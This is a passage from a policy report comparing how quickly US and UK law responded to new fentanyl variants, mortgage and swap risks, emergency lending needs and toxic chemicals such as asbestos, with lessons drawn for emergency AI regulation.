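The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. To add a drug permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) first asks the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, and it must stop if the department recommends against control. It then weighs eight factors, including the drug's effects and the risk to public health. Finally, it gives public notice and offers a hearing, and opponents can challenge the result in an appeals court. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court cited a 1984 Senate estimate that this process usually took 6 to 12 months after officials identified a dangerous drug.

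It now seems to take longer, at least for variants of fentanyl, a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. The DEA asked the health department to evaluate 16 variants in April and October 2019. According to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), the department finished 11 evaluations in July 2020 and four in March 2021. Even the quickest evaluations took at least nine months, after which the DEA still had to complete its own procedure.

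In 1984 Congress created a faster route by letting the DEA put a drug in Schedule I temporarily if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA considers only three of the eight factors, gives 30 days' notice and does not need the health department's approval. A temporary order originally lasted one year, or 18 months if the DEA had begun permanent scheduling. It can now last two years, or three if permanent scheduling has begun.

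The formal steps are quick. *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017), a DEA notice of 13 December, proposed to ban seven named fentanyl variants, and the agency issued the order 50 days later. But DEA officials told GAO that a temporary order for a single new variant typically took more than a year. As with OSHA's standards, much of the delay comes before the agency publishes anything. Evidence of harm can be difficult to gather when few studies exist and laboratories cannot yet detect the drug.

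The Supreme Court considered the power to ban drugs temporarily after police found a drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. They were making "Euphoria", a stimulant that the DEA had temporarily banned in 1987. The Toubys accepted that "imminent hazard" was an intelligible principle but argued that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decision creates a crime. The justices unanimously upheld the power. They didn't decide whether Congress had to do so, because they thought the statute had enough limits either way. The government had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the scale of the abuse and the risk to public health. It also had to publish a notice, consider any comments from the health department and find that the drug met the usual criteria for Schedule I.

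The statute barred direct lawsuits against a temporary order. The Court accepted the bar because it lasted at most 18 months and a defendant could still challenge the order at trial. Two justices wrote separately that their votes depended on this right to challenge. None of the statute's limits required Congress to name a drug in advance.

### The Analogue Act

Congress tried a general standard in the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if they prove that the seller intended people to consume it and that its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. They must also prove that it has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claimed or intended that it would.

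The act covers a new drug from the day a chemist invents it, but a jury must later decide whether the drug is similar enough to a listed one. Officials told GAO that these trials become a "battle of the experts". Researchers cannot ethically test such a drug on people, so the experts have to infer its effects. Three cases involved the same substance, which was not a fentanyl variant. It was found to be an analogue in two of them and found not to be one in the third. Some prosecutors therefore avoid the act and bring charges over a listed drug if the case involves one.

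Sellers face uncertainty too. In 2011 Stephen McFadden was supplying a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. He labelled some of his products "not for human consumption" and others as free of certain listed drugs and their analogues. A jury convicted him. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what McFadden needed to know to be guilty. The government had to prove either that he knew the substance was illegal under the federal drug laws, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew which substance he was selling, even if he did not know its legal status.

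McFadden had also argued that the act would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the similarities. The Court disagreed, partly because requiring proof of knowledge already reduces vagueness. Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. People use both dextromethorphan and hydrocodone as cough suppressants and as recreational drugs, and he challenged readers to say which one is a controlled substance (hydrocodone is).

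The general standard let police pursue McFadden before the DEA had listed his products. But the list made the law clear to other sellers sooner. The DEA temporarily banned two of the main ingredients in October 2011, while the Supreme Court did not settle what prosecutors had to prove under the general standard until June 2015.

### Banning a whole class

Between 2015 and early 2018, the DEA issued eight temporary orders against 17 fentanyl variants. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018), published on 6 February, explains that after each ban, manufacturers abroad altered the molecule and traffickers sold the result as legal. This time the agency used its temporary power to ban an entire class. It had notified the health department three months earlier and the public 39 days earlier.

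The order lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings or attaching certain groups of atoms to a particular part. Any substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of these ways is in Schedule I, unless another listing already covers it. The class includes thousands of possible substances, many of which nobody has made. When the DEA later identified five members, it only had to announce their names, in *Chemical names of previously controlled fentanyl related substances* (2019), because they had been illegal since the original order.

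The DEA deliberately left a drug's effects out of the definition, because otherwise nobody would know whether a new variant was illegal until someone had tested it. Health officials replied that including effects would avoid banning harmless substances. The tobacco cases favour defining a product by what it does, but such a definition works quickly only if the effect is easy to measure.

An opioid's chemical structure usually predicts its effects. In 1985 the DEA temporarily banned two substances because they resembled fentanyl, then lifted the bans the next year after finding no evidence that people would abuse them. The 2018 definition excludes both, and all 15 substances it covers that the health department had evaluated by March 2021 had a high potential for abuse. But the definition would also have covered remifentanil, a painkiller used in surgery, if that drug had not already been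 in Schedule II. The amount of computation used to train an AI model predicts what the model can do much less reliably than structure predicts an opioid's effects.

A temporary order could last three years at most. To make the ban permanent, the DEA needed the health department to evaluate the whole class, and officials doubted it could do this for thousands of substances. In March 2021, more than three years after the order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (Federal Register, 2021) proposed permanently listing just ten of them.

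Congress therefore had to extend the class ban several times, first on 6 February 2020, the day the order was due to expire. At a U.S. House of Representatives (2021) hearing in December, members discussed moving the deadline from late January to 18 February. More than 100 civil rights groups opposed a class-wide ban because it would expose more people to mandatory prison sentences. A dealer with 100 grams of a mixture containing any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue generally faces at least ten years in prison.

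The last extension ran until 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025). In July 2025, Congress put the DEA's five-part definition into the statute through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act. The act also made research on Schedule I drugs easier. But the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the act has no fast procedure for removing a substance that turns out to be harmless.

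### Britain's general ban

Britain had controlled fentanyl variants as a class since 1986, and the DEA based its own definition on the British one. But the British lists repeatedly failed to cover other drugs. Mephedrone, a stimulant, spread in 2009. Ministers banned it in April 2010, and shops switched to other "legal highs".

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 took effect on 26 May of that year. It prohibits the supply of any substance that affects people's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that older laws control. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and similar institutions. British prosecutors, unlike American prosecutors under the Analogue Act, do not have to show that a substance resembles a banned drug.

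Prosecutors still have to show that a substance is psychoactive and not exempt. In 2017, two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because of arguments that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that defence in October that year for gas sold for recreation.

The government's review of the act, published in November 2018, found that shops had largely stopped selling these drugs openly. In England and Wales, the share of adults under 60 who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% in 2015–16 to 0.4% in 2017–18. But street dealers had taken over much of the supply, new substances were still appearing, and use remained a serious problem among prisoners and homeless people. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, which looked like a success for the act, but rose to 125 in 2018.

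| Legal response | Time to cover a newly invented drug | Time to create the response |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent scheduling | 6 to 12 months in 1984; probably longer now | Available since the 1970 act |
| Temporary scheduling | At least 30 days; typically over a year for a fentanyl variant | Available since 1984 |
| Analogue Act | None on paper; until a verdict in practice | Available since 1986 |
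| Fentanyl class order | None, if the drug fits the definition | About 2½ years from the first of the recent bans in July 2015; 10 years to a permanent statute |
| Britain's 2016 act | None on paper | About 7 years from the spread of mephedrone |

The class order looks much slower when measured from an earlier date. American officials knew about fentanyl variants in 1985, and Britain's class definition dates from 1986, so the United States could have adopted one about three decades sooner than it did.

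### Legal coverage and harm

The class order probably discouraged chemists from inventing new fentanyl variants. The DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it. Police laboratory reports are weaker evidence of an effect. Reports of variants that were not individually listed fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019, mostly because the DEA had listed 11 variants by name shortly before the class order, which removed them from the later count. Adding back their 5,065 reports leaves a fall of only 17%. GAO did not try to determine the cause, and China's own class ban in May 2019 may also have contributed.

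The supply of fentanyl itself kept growing. The number of US border seizures of fentanyl and its variants from China fell from 352 in the 2018 fiscal year to ten in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year. Over the same period, the number from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, as criminal groups there imported raw chemicals and made the drug themselves. Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that US overdose deaths reached a record of more than 93,000 in 2020, while the class ban was in force.

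Those deaths do not show that the class ban failed at its narrower task, because ordinary fentanyl, which was already on the list, dominated the trade. By 2024, federal courts were sentencing about ten times as many people for trafficking fentanyl as for trafficking its analogues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. Deaths from synthetic opioids fell sharply that year, but the class ban had not changed, so it cannot easily explain the fall.

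Some of the market also moved to nitazenes, powerful opioids whose structure is unrelated to fentanyl's. The class order did not cover them, so the DEA went back to banning them by name, starting with isotonitazene in August 2020. A 2019 bill in Congress would have covered nitazenes because it defined a class of opioids by how they act on the body.

Even that might not have kept nitazenes off the streets. Britain's 2016 act made it illegal to supply any nitazene from the start, yet Reuters reports that they were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and Drink and Drugs News reports that this may be pushing the market towards other substances. Such drugs are easy to smuggle because, as the head of the EU's drugs agency told Euronews, one gram can make several thousand lethal doses.

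Britain's general ban worked best on shops, which had premises to inspect and a business to lose. Companies that build frontier models are more like those shops than street dealers, so a broad AI law could change their behaviour quickly. It would have less effect on anonymous users who modify published weights.

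## Finance: mortgages, swaps, emergency loans and systemic firms

The DEA repeatedly used its temporary power against new drugs. US financial regulators have had equally broad powers. They have sometimes left these powers unused for years, but they used one overnight in 2008.

Two of these powers belonged to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. In 1932 Congress let the Fed make emergency loans, and in 1994 Congress let it ban unfair mortgage lending. A third power was in dispute. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, asked whether it should do more about a fast-growing private market. Congress created the fourth after the 2008 crisis, when it set up a council that can place large financial firms under the Fed's supervision.

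The insurance company AIG was involved in all four areas. It sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a loan or bond fails, on investments backed by risky mortgages. When those investments lost value, AIG needed an emergency loan to survive. Five years later, it was one of the first firms the new council designated as systemically important.

### Unfair mortgages

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 combined a specific rule with a broad mandate. The rule applied to unusually expensive refinancing and home-improvement loans, defined as those with an interest rate more than ten percentage points above the rate on comparable government debt, or with fees above the greater of $400 or 8% of the loan. The act banned several risky terms in these loans and barred lenders from ignoring the borrower's ability to repay.

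The act's mandate went further, stating that the Fed "shall prohibit" practices connected with mortgage loans that it finds unfair, deceptive or designed to evade the law. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a staff report for the official inquiry into the crisis, explains that the Senate committee wanted the Fed to have this power because new products and practices might emerge.

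According to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024), many of the lending practices that prompted the act became much more common over the next decade, but generally at interest rates below its threshold. In 2000 the Fed held hearings, and two federal departments published a report on abusive lending. Fed staff then proposed barring lenders from granting any mortgage based solely on the value of the house, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. Senior officials rejected the idea, according to *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report.

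Instead, in December 2001 the Fed lowered the interest-rate trigger to eight percentage points, the lowest the act allowed, and counted some credit insurance as part of a loan's cost. Its economists expected this to raise the act's coverage of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit records, from 9% to as much as 38%. The actual figure was about 1%, partly because lenders changed their terms to stay below the new triggers. The insurance change worked better, as lenders largely stopped selling policies that charged the whole premium upfront.

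The Fed did not use the mandate again until July 2008, when it issued a rule covering virtually all subprime loans. The rule required lenders to verify borrowers' income and assets and consider whether they could repay. By then the subprime market had been shut for a year, and the rule did not take effect until October 2009. In April 2008, the Center for Responsible Lending (2008), a consumer group, had told the Fed that many of the lenders responsible were already gone.

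Some state legislatures were faster. In 1999 North Carolina set its own fee trigger at 5% and banned repeated refinancing that did not benefit the borrower, and other states copied the law. But two federal regulators declared that such laws did not bind the banks and thrifts they supervised.

Fed officials gave several reasons for waiting. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a broad ban might have stopped fair loans, while a detailed one would have been easy to evade. This is Diver's problem of precision, and the 2001 rule had shown that evasion was a real risk. Officials also feared cutting off credit to people who had long struggled to get a mortgage. Although the Fed could write rules for every mortgage lender, it could not routinely inspect the independent companies that made many of the subprime loans. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor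 who wanted stricter supervision, compared this to outlawing murder with "no cops on the beat".

The Fed had also chosen not to inspect lenders it had the authority to inspect, which weakens the point about inspection. In January 1998 it adopted a formal policy not to routinely examine the non-bank subsidiaries of bank holding companies for consumer compliance, and not to investigate complaints about them. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman until 2006, argued that it lacked the staff and that partial supervision would give lenders an undeserved seal of approval. But the Fed pays its own costs from the interest it earns, so it could have hired more examiners without asking Congress for money.

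A duty to check that borrowers can repay would also have largely solved Alvarez's problem, because officials would not have had to list every abusive product. Sheila Bair, who headed the agency that insures bank deposits, called a rule of this kind the "one bullet" that might have prevented the crisis. She probably overstated its effect, because banks' heavy borrowing and the fall in house prices also mattered. Still, Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, had shared the Fed's doubts about the 1994 power but later decided that it had probably been the best tool available against unsafe mortgages.

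The word "shall" in the act made little difference. Senator Christopher Dodd argued that the Fed had failed in a legal obligation, but the act required it to ban only practices it had itself found to be unfair, and an agency can avoid such a duty by never making the finding.

### The dispute over swaps

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. Banks and companies negotiated most swaps privately. The CFTC mainly regulated futures, which are standard contracts traded on exchanges. In 1993 it exempted most swaps from its rules without deciding whether they legally counted as futures.

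On 7 May 1998, the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked the public whether those exemptions still suited the market. Its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) was only a "concept release", which raised questions without proposing a rule. The same day, the heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) that expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction.

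Their objection had a serious legal basis. The SEC told Congress that ordinary swaps were not futures. If the CFTC suggested otherwise, a company losing money on a swap could try to escape it by claiming the contract was an illegal off-exchange future. This uncertainty could have disrupted existing contracts before the CFTC made any new rules.

The three officials asked Congress to block the CFTC. On 30 July, Born (1998) opposed their bill in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* because it would have stopped her agency from acting even in an emergency. Less than two months later, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. Fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. In October, Congress nevertheless froze the CFTC's power to make new rules on swaps until the following spring.

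Born left in 1999. That November a working group of the same four agencies, with a new CFTC chair, unanimously recommended excluding most swaps from regulation. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the findings, the committee's chairman said he had requested the study after the CFTC hinted that it might "unilaterally regulate these instruments". In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed most swaps between large investors from the CFTC's authority and barred the SEC from writing preventive rules for them.

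The 2000 act was a specific rule against regulating, and it left later officials with little power to respond when the market changed. The face value of credit default swaps grew from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to about $58 trillion three years later, although the sums at risk were far smaller because many contracts offset each other. AIG sold these swaps without setting aside enough money to cover them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the act a key turning point on the way to the crisis. The CFTC might not have prevented the damage, however, since Born had only asked questions and credit default swaps were still rare in 1998.

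In July 2010, Congress reversed course in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. Standard swaps must now go through a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller and collects collateral from both as prices move. The parties must trade these swaps on an exchange or a similar platform if one offers them, and must report all swaps to a database. Dealers must register, hold capital against losses and exchange collateral on swaps that are not cleared. The CFTC and the SEC, which share regulation of the market, must keep reviewing which types of swap need clearing, so the law can cover contracts invented after 2010.

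Congress gave the two agencies about a year to write most of the rules, and both missed the deadline. The CFTC began registering dealers at the end of 2012 and first required clearing in March 2013. The SEC, which has the smaller part of the market, did not require its dealers to register until late 2021, nearly nine years after the CFTC, even though both agencies had detailed instructions and the same deadline.

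### Emergency loans

Congress added the emergency lending power, section 13(3), to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932 so that businesses other than banks could borrow from the Fed in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* notes that the original text required the votes of five members of the Fed's board. The borrower also had to be unable to get credit elsewhere and had to offer security that satisfied the Fed. The Fed made some small loans under this power in the 1930s and then none until March 2008, when it lent first to keep the investment bank Bear Stearns open and then to help JPMorgan Chase buy it.

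AIG ran out of cash that September. Its swaps required it to hand over more collateral if the insured investments lost value or its own credit rating fell. Rating agencies downgraded it on Monday 15 September. On Tuesday the Fed's board authorised a two-year loan of up to $85 billion. AIG pledged its assets, agreed to a high interest rate and gave the government a 79.9% stake. The Fed did not have to write a rule, hold a hearing or prove that AIG had broken the law.

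Starr, AIG's largest shareholder before the rescue, sued over the terms. In 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Fed had no power to demand ownership of a borrower, but awarded no damages because AIG's shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court threw out Starr's claims in 2017, ruling that they belonged to AIG, and never decided whether the rescue's terms were lawful.

The Fed had refused to save another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt the day before the AIG loan. Bernanke and other officials later said they'd had no legal choice because Lehman could not offer enough security, whereas AIG owned valuable insurance businesses. But eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" and that investors had had time to prepare for the failure. The economist Laurence Ball argued in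 a 2018 book that Lehman had ample collateral and that officials never properly assessed it.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that officials chose to let Lehman fail. Their reasons included the lack of a buyer, fear of the political reaction and a mistaken belief that the financial system could cope. Three dissenting commissioners thought that officials had no option that was both legal and workable. The evidence suggests that officials had a legal choice, although a loan might only have delayed the bankruptcy. The law required loans to be secured to the lender's satisfaction, and such flexible wording makes it hard to tell whether an agency could not act or did not want to.

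Congress narrowed the emergency lending power in 2010. The Federal Reserve (2015) explained that it could now lend only through broad programmes that supply cash to the financial system, not to rescue a failing firm. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme, and insolvent companies cannot borrow. American Banker's *Dodd-Frank Limits Fed's Flexibility in a Crisis* noted that the change ruled out support for rescue takeovers like that of Bear Stearns.

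Some members of Congress wanted to go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2015) describes a bill that would have required the consent of three-quarters of the presidents of the Fed's regional banks. Janet Yellen, then Fed chair, objected that it would "essentially repeal" what remained of the Fed's ability to act in a crisis. The House passed the bill, but it did not become law.

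The Fed still acted quickly under its narrower power. Markets began to fall sharply over COVID-19 in late February 2020, and on 17 March the Fed announced programmes to buy companies' short-term debt and lend to securities dealers. By 9 April it had added support for mid-sized companies, states and cities. Verret (2023) argues that the 2010 limits did not restrain the Fed in practice and that private parties should be able to enforce them in court. But the approval requirement did have an effect, because the Treasury secretary refused to extend several programmes beyond the end of 2020.

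The 2010 act removed the Fed's power to rescue a single firm, but it did not noticeably slow the Fed's response to the banking panic of March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank revealed large losses on Wednesday the 8th, and regulators closed it on Friday. On Sunday the Fed announced a programme of one-year loans to banks. Any eligible bank could apply, as the act required, and could borrow against government bonds at face value even if the bonds' market value had fallen.

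### Designating systemic firms

The Dodd-Frank Act sought to avoid rescues like AIG's by making large firms safer. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a financial company that is not a bank if its distress or its activities "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists 11 factors the council must consider, such as a firm's borrowing, its links with other large firms and its reliance on short-term funding. The last is any other risk-related factor the council thinks appropriate.

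The council first screens firms using information that is public or already held by regulators, then collects more from the firms that remain. A firm facing designation can argue its case at a hearing. Two-thirds of the ten voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must approve the designation. The firm then has 30 days to sue, and the court decides only whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious". If the designation stands, the Fed supervises the firm and must set stricter standards for matters such as capital and access to cash. The council must reconsider each designation every year.

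The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated AIG and GE Capital, a large lender, as systemically important in July 2013, followed by the insurers Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued and won in March 2016. The judge found that the council had assumed MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, although its own guidance committed it to considering how vulnerable a firm was to distress. She also ruled that the council should have considered what designation would cost the company. The council appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018.

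The council itself released the other three firms between 2016 and 2018. By then, GE Capital had sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%, so designation probably reduced the risk in that case. Prudential, by contrast, had grown. The Fed never finished the stricter standards for these firms, so none of the four had to meet them.

Each recent administration has rewritten the guidance. In 2019 the council made designation a last resort and promised to weigh its costs and benefits first. In 2023 it removed both conditions. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, reports that the council voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), which two other groups joined, objects that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms.

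In July the council was still working on the final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). Treasury staff also briefed the council on the work of its AI working group. The September meeting covered household finances, bank regulation and the budget (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). No firm has been under designation since October 2018, and the council has not designated one since MetLife.

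### Why agencies used some powers and not others

| Hazard | First public evidence | Safeguard in force | Response time | Lasting response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive mortgages | June 2000, federal report | October 2009 | More than 9 years | 10 years, when Congress extended the protections |
| Risks from swaps | September 1998, hedge fund's near collapse | March 2013 | 14½ years | 14½ years, under a new statute |
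| AIG's losses | February 2008, company's disclosure | 16 September 2008 | 7 months | More than 9 years, when the lawsuit failed |
| Pandemic credit freeze | Late February 2020 | 17 March 2020 | 3 weeks | About 5 weeks, when Congress funded more lending |
| Banks' losses from higher interest rates | December 2022, council's report | 12 March 2023 | 3 months | Not tested |
| Systemic firms other than banks | September 2008 | Stricter standards never applied | None | None |

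Like the emergency authorisation of a vaccine, the emergency loans offer help without imposing a duty on anyone who declines it. They also look faster if the response is timed from the panic rather than from earlier warnings. AIG disclosed seven months before its rescue that its auditors had found serious weaknesses in how it valued its swaps. The council's 2022 annual report mentioned the danger of rising interest rates, but regulators took no public action until banks began to fail. Even counting from the early warnings, the Fed was years faster to use its lending power than its mortgage power.

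The views of the people in charge explain some of this. Gramlich said he had privately urged Greenspan to act against abusive lenders, but "He was opposed to it, so I did not really pursue it." Yet a change of leader was not enough to make the Fed act quickly on mortgages. Bernanke took over in February 2006, and under him the Fed took well over two years to adopt the mortgage rule and one day to approve the AIG loan.

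Poor information is a less convincing explanation. Agencies seem to demand much stronger evidence to restrict firms than to rescue them. GAO found in 2004 that there were no comprehensive data on predatory lending, and consumer advocates complained that the Fed dismissed their cases as anecdotes. Patricia McCoy, a law professor who sat on the Fed's consumer council, said the Fed wanted proof of a threat to the whole system. Yet the Fed knew even less about AIG, which it did not supervise, and committed $85 billion after studying the company for a few days.

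Industry opposition fits the record better. AIG wanted a loan, while mortgage lenders stood to lose business and MetLife went to court. McCoy (2009) adds that lenders and regulators were in a "race to the bottom". Lenders could move to a more lenient regulator, so each agency had a reason not to be the strictest. Greenspan also feared Congress, which was reasonable after what had happened to the CFTC. In PBS's *Greenspan Defends Fed's Role in Run-up to Financial Crisis* (2010), he says that if the Fed had tried to restrain the housing boom, "the Congress would have clamped down on us".

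In 2012 the council used another broadly worded power in the Dodd-Frank Act to designate eight payment and clearing companies, and all eight designations remain in force. The Congressional Research Service suggests that these caused little controversy because the companies kept their existing regulators and faced rules similar to those they already had. The companies also gained access to accounts and emergency credit at the Fed. Separately, the act lets the Fed cap a large firm's debt at 15 times its equity if the council finds a "grave threat" to financial stability. Under a similar provision, the Fed can limit a large bank's activities or make it sell assets. The Fed has never used either of these emergency powers, although it made emergency loans in both 2020 and 2023.

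A visible crisis also helps regulators act. Alvarez said the Fed was in "reactive mode" before 2007, reassured by a long history of few mortgage defaults. The Congressional Research Service likewise doubts that regulators can easily impose costs on an industry while a threat is still abstract. But a visible crisis was not enough in 1998, when Congress restricted the CFTC's power to act a month after the public near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management.

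Regulators therefore acted within days when the harm was already visible and the affected companies wanted help. An agency trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would usually have neither advantage. The emergency orders in some AI bills would restrict developers, so the chance that an agency fails to issue one (*s* in the earlier model) is probably much higher than the Fed's record on emergency loans suggests.

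Congress could lower that chance by changing what starts the agency's duty. The 1994 mortgage act required action only after the Fed had made a finding, and set no date for deciding whether to make one. An AI statute could require the regulator to publish a reasoned decision within, say, 60 days of receiving credible evidence of a severe risk, whether or not it decides to act. Agencies do miss deadlines, as the CFTC and the SEC did after 2010, but a deadline gives Congress and the courts something definite to enforce.

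## Chemicals: asbestos under an open standard and additives under a fixed rule

The Fed's power over unfair mortgages depended on a finding that it could decline to make. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA a similar power over most industrial chemicals, requiring it to restrict any chemical it found to pose an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Congress had taken almost the opposite approach to food in 1958, when it banned any additive found to cause cancer. The chemicals law produced very few restrictions in its first 40 years, while the food law became stricter as laboratories improved, though its wording did not change.

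### The asbestos ban of 1989

The 1976 act listed remedies ranging from warnings to a total ban, and required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" one that gave adequate protection. It also made the EPA's rules easier to overturn. Courts usually ask whether an agency's rule is arbitrary, but under this act they had to reject a restriction that lacked "substantial evidence".

Asbestos causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, so it looked like an easy case for regulation. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action, proposed a ban in 1986, and in July 1989 issued a final rule banning most asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1996. It expected the rule to save between 148 and 202 lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule.

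In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Smith (1991) wrote for the court that the EPA had considered only a ban and no further regulation, and had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. He reasoned that the act required the EPA to start with the mildest remedy and work upwards, showing why each one was inadequate before moving to the next.

Smith also objected to the cost. By the EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over 13 years, at $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA argued that the ban would save more lives after that, but it had not estimated how many, and Smith would not let "unquantified benefits" justify any price. This was a fair criticism, because asbestos diseases take decades to appear and the EPA could have used a longer period. An AI regulator would find it much harder to quantify the benefits of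 its rules, since nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent. The evidence for these products was stronger, but a study the EPA had commissioned warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. The EPA had not compared the possible road deaths with the cancers it would prevent. It had also added a new method of estimating exposure after the public hearings closed, which raised the expected benefits by more than a third.

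The court did uphold the ban on new uses of asbestos, although nobody could weigh the costs and benefits of products that did not exist yet. It relied on the act's wording, which covered a chemical that "will present" an unreasonable risk. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists flooring felt and several kinds of paper among the products that also stayed banned. The broad mandate therefore let EPA ban unforeseen uses but failed to stop established ones.

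### Five chemicals in 40 years

According to the legal scholar Rothschild (2024), the EPA did not try to ban a chemical under this power again after its defeat, and many people came to regard the act as a dead letter. In 1994, GAO counted five existing chemicals or chemical groups, including asbestos, that the EPA had restricted under the act. The total was still five in 2006, when EPA officials told GAO that the legal standard was high enough to discourage them from using their powers. The total remained five in 2013, when GAO's *Chemical Regulation* compared it with the tens of thousands of chemicals listed for commercial use.

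All five restrictions came before the 1991 ruling, so the court probably did discourage the agency. But five in 15 years was already slow. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* notes that the act did not specifically require the EPA to review existing chemicals.

Congress had left little to the EPA's judgement on one of the five, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are oily chemicals used in electrical equipment. It named them in the act and banned their manufacture from January 1979. This specific rule took effect more than ten years before the first stage of the asbestos ban, but Congress could write it only because scientists had been finding PCBs in wildlife since 1966.

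### The 2016 reform

In June 2016 Congress kept the "unreasonable risk" standard but changed how the EPA must apply it. The EPA must now ignore costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. It must consider them when it chooses a remedy, but it no longer has to choose the least burdensome one. It also has to keep reviewing existing chemicals, and began with ten in December 2016. It has three years to evaluate each chemical, or three and a half with an extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it has a year to propose restrictions and another year to make them final, with limited extensions.

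The reform led the EPA to restrict chemicals faster. In 2024 alone it issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals, as many as it had restricted in the four decades before the reform. But GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency set the scope of the first ten evaluations on time and then missed all but one of the later deadlines. The EPA mainly blamed a shortage of staff.

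The EPA was also late with the next group of chemicals. Environmental groups sued, and E&E News' *EPA agrees to new deadlines for overdue chemical reviews* describes proposed settlements giving the agency until the end of 2026 to finish 22 evaluations, more than three years after the original deadline. The new deadlines had some effect. E&E News' *EPA rushes to finish 6 chemical reviews by year’s end* reports that the agency was on track to complete six by the end of 2025, although a judge gave it four more months for another. In mid-2026, the EPA still had to issue final rules for three of the first ten chemicals and propose rules for 14 chemicals, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

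The act stops states from adding their own restrictions on a chemical while the EPA evaluates it, but this bar lifts automatically if the EPA misses its deadline. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that the EPA's lateness has opened more than a dozen chemicals to state regulation. Companies that dislike differing state laws therefore have a reason to want the EPA to finish on time.

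### Two rulings in 2026

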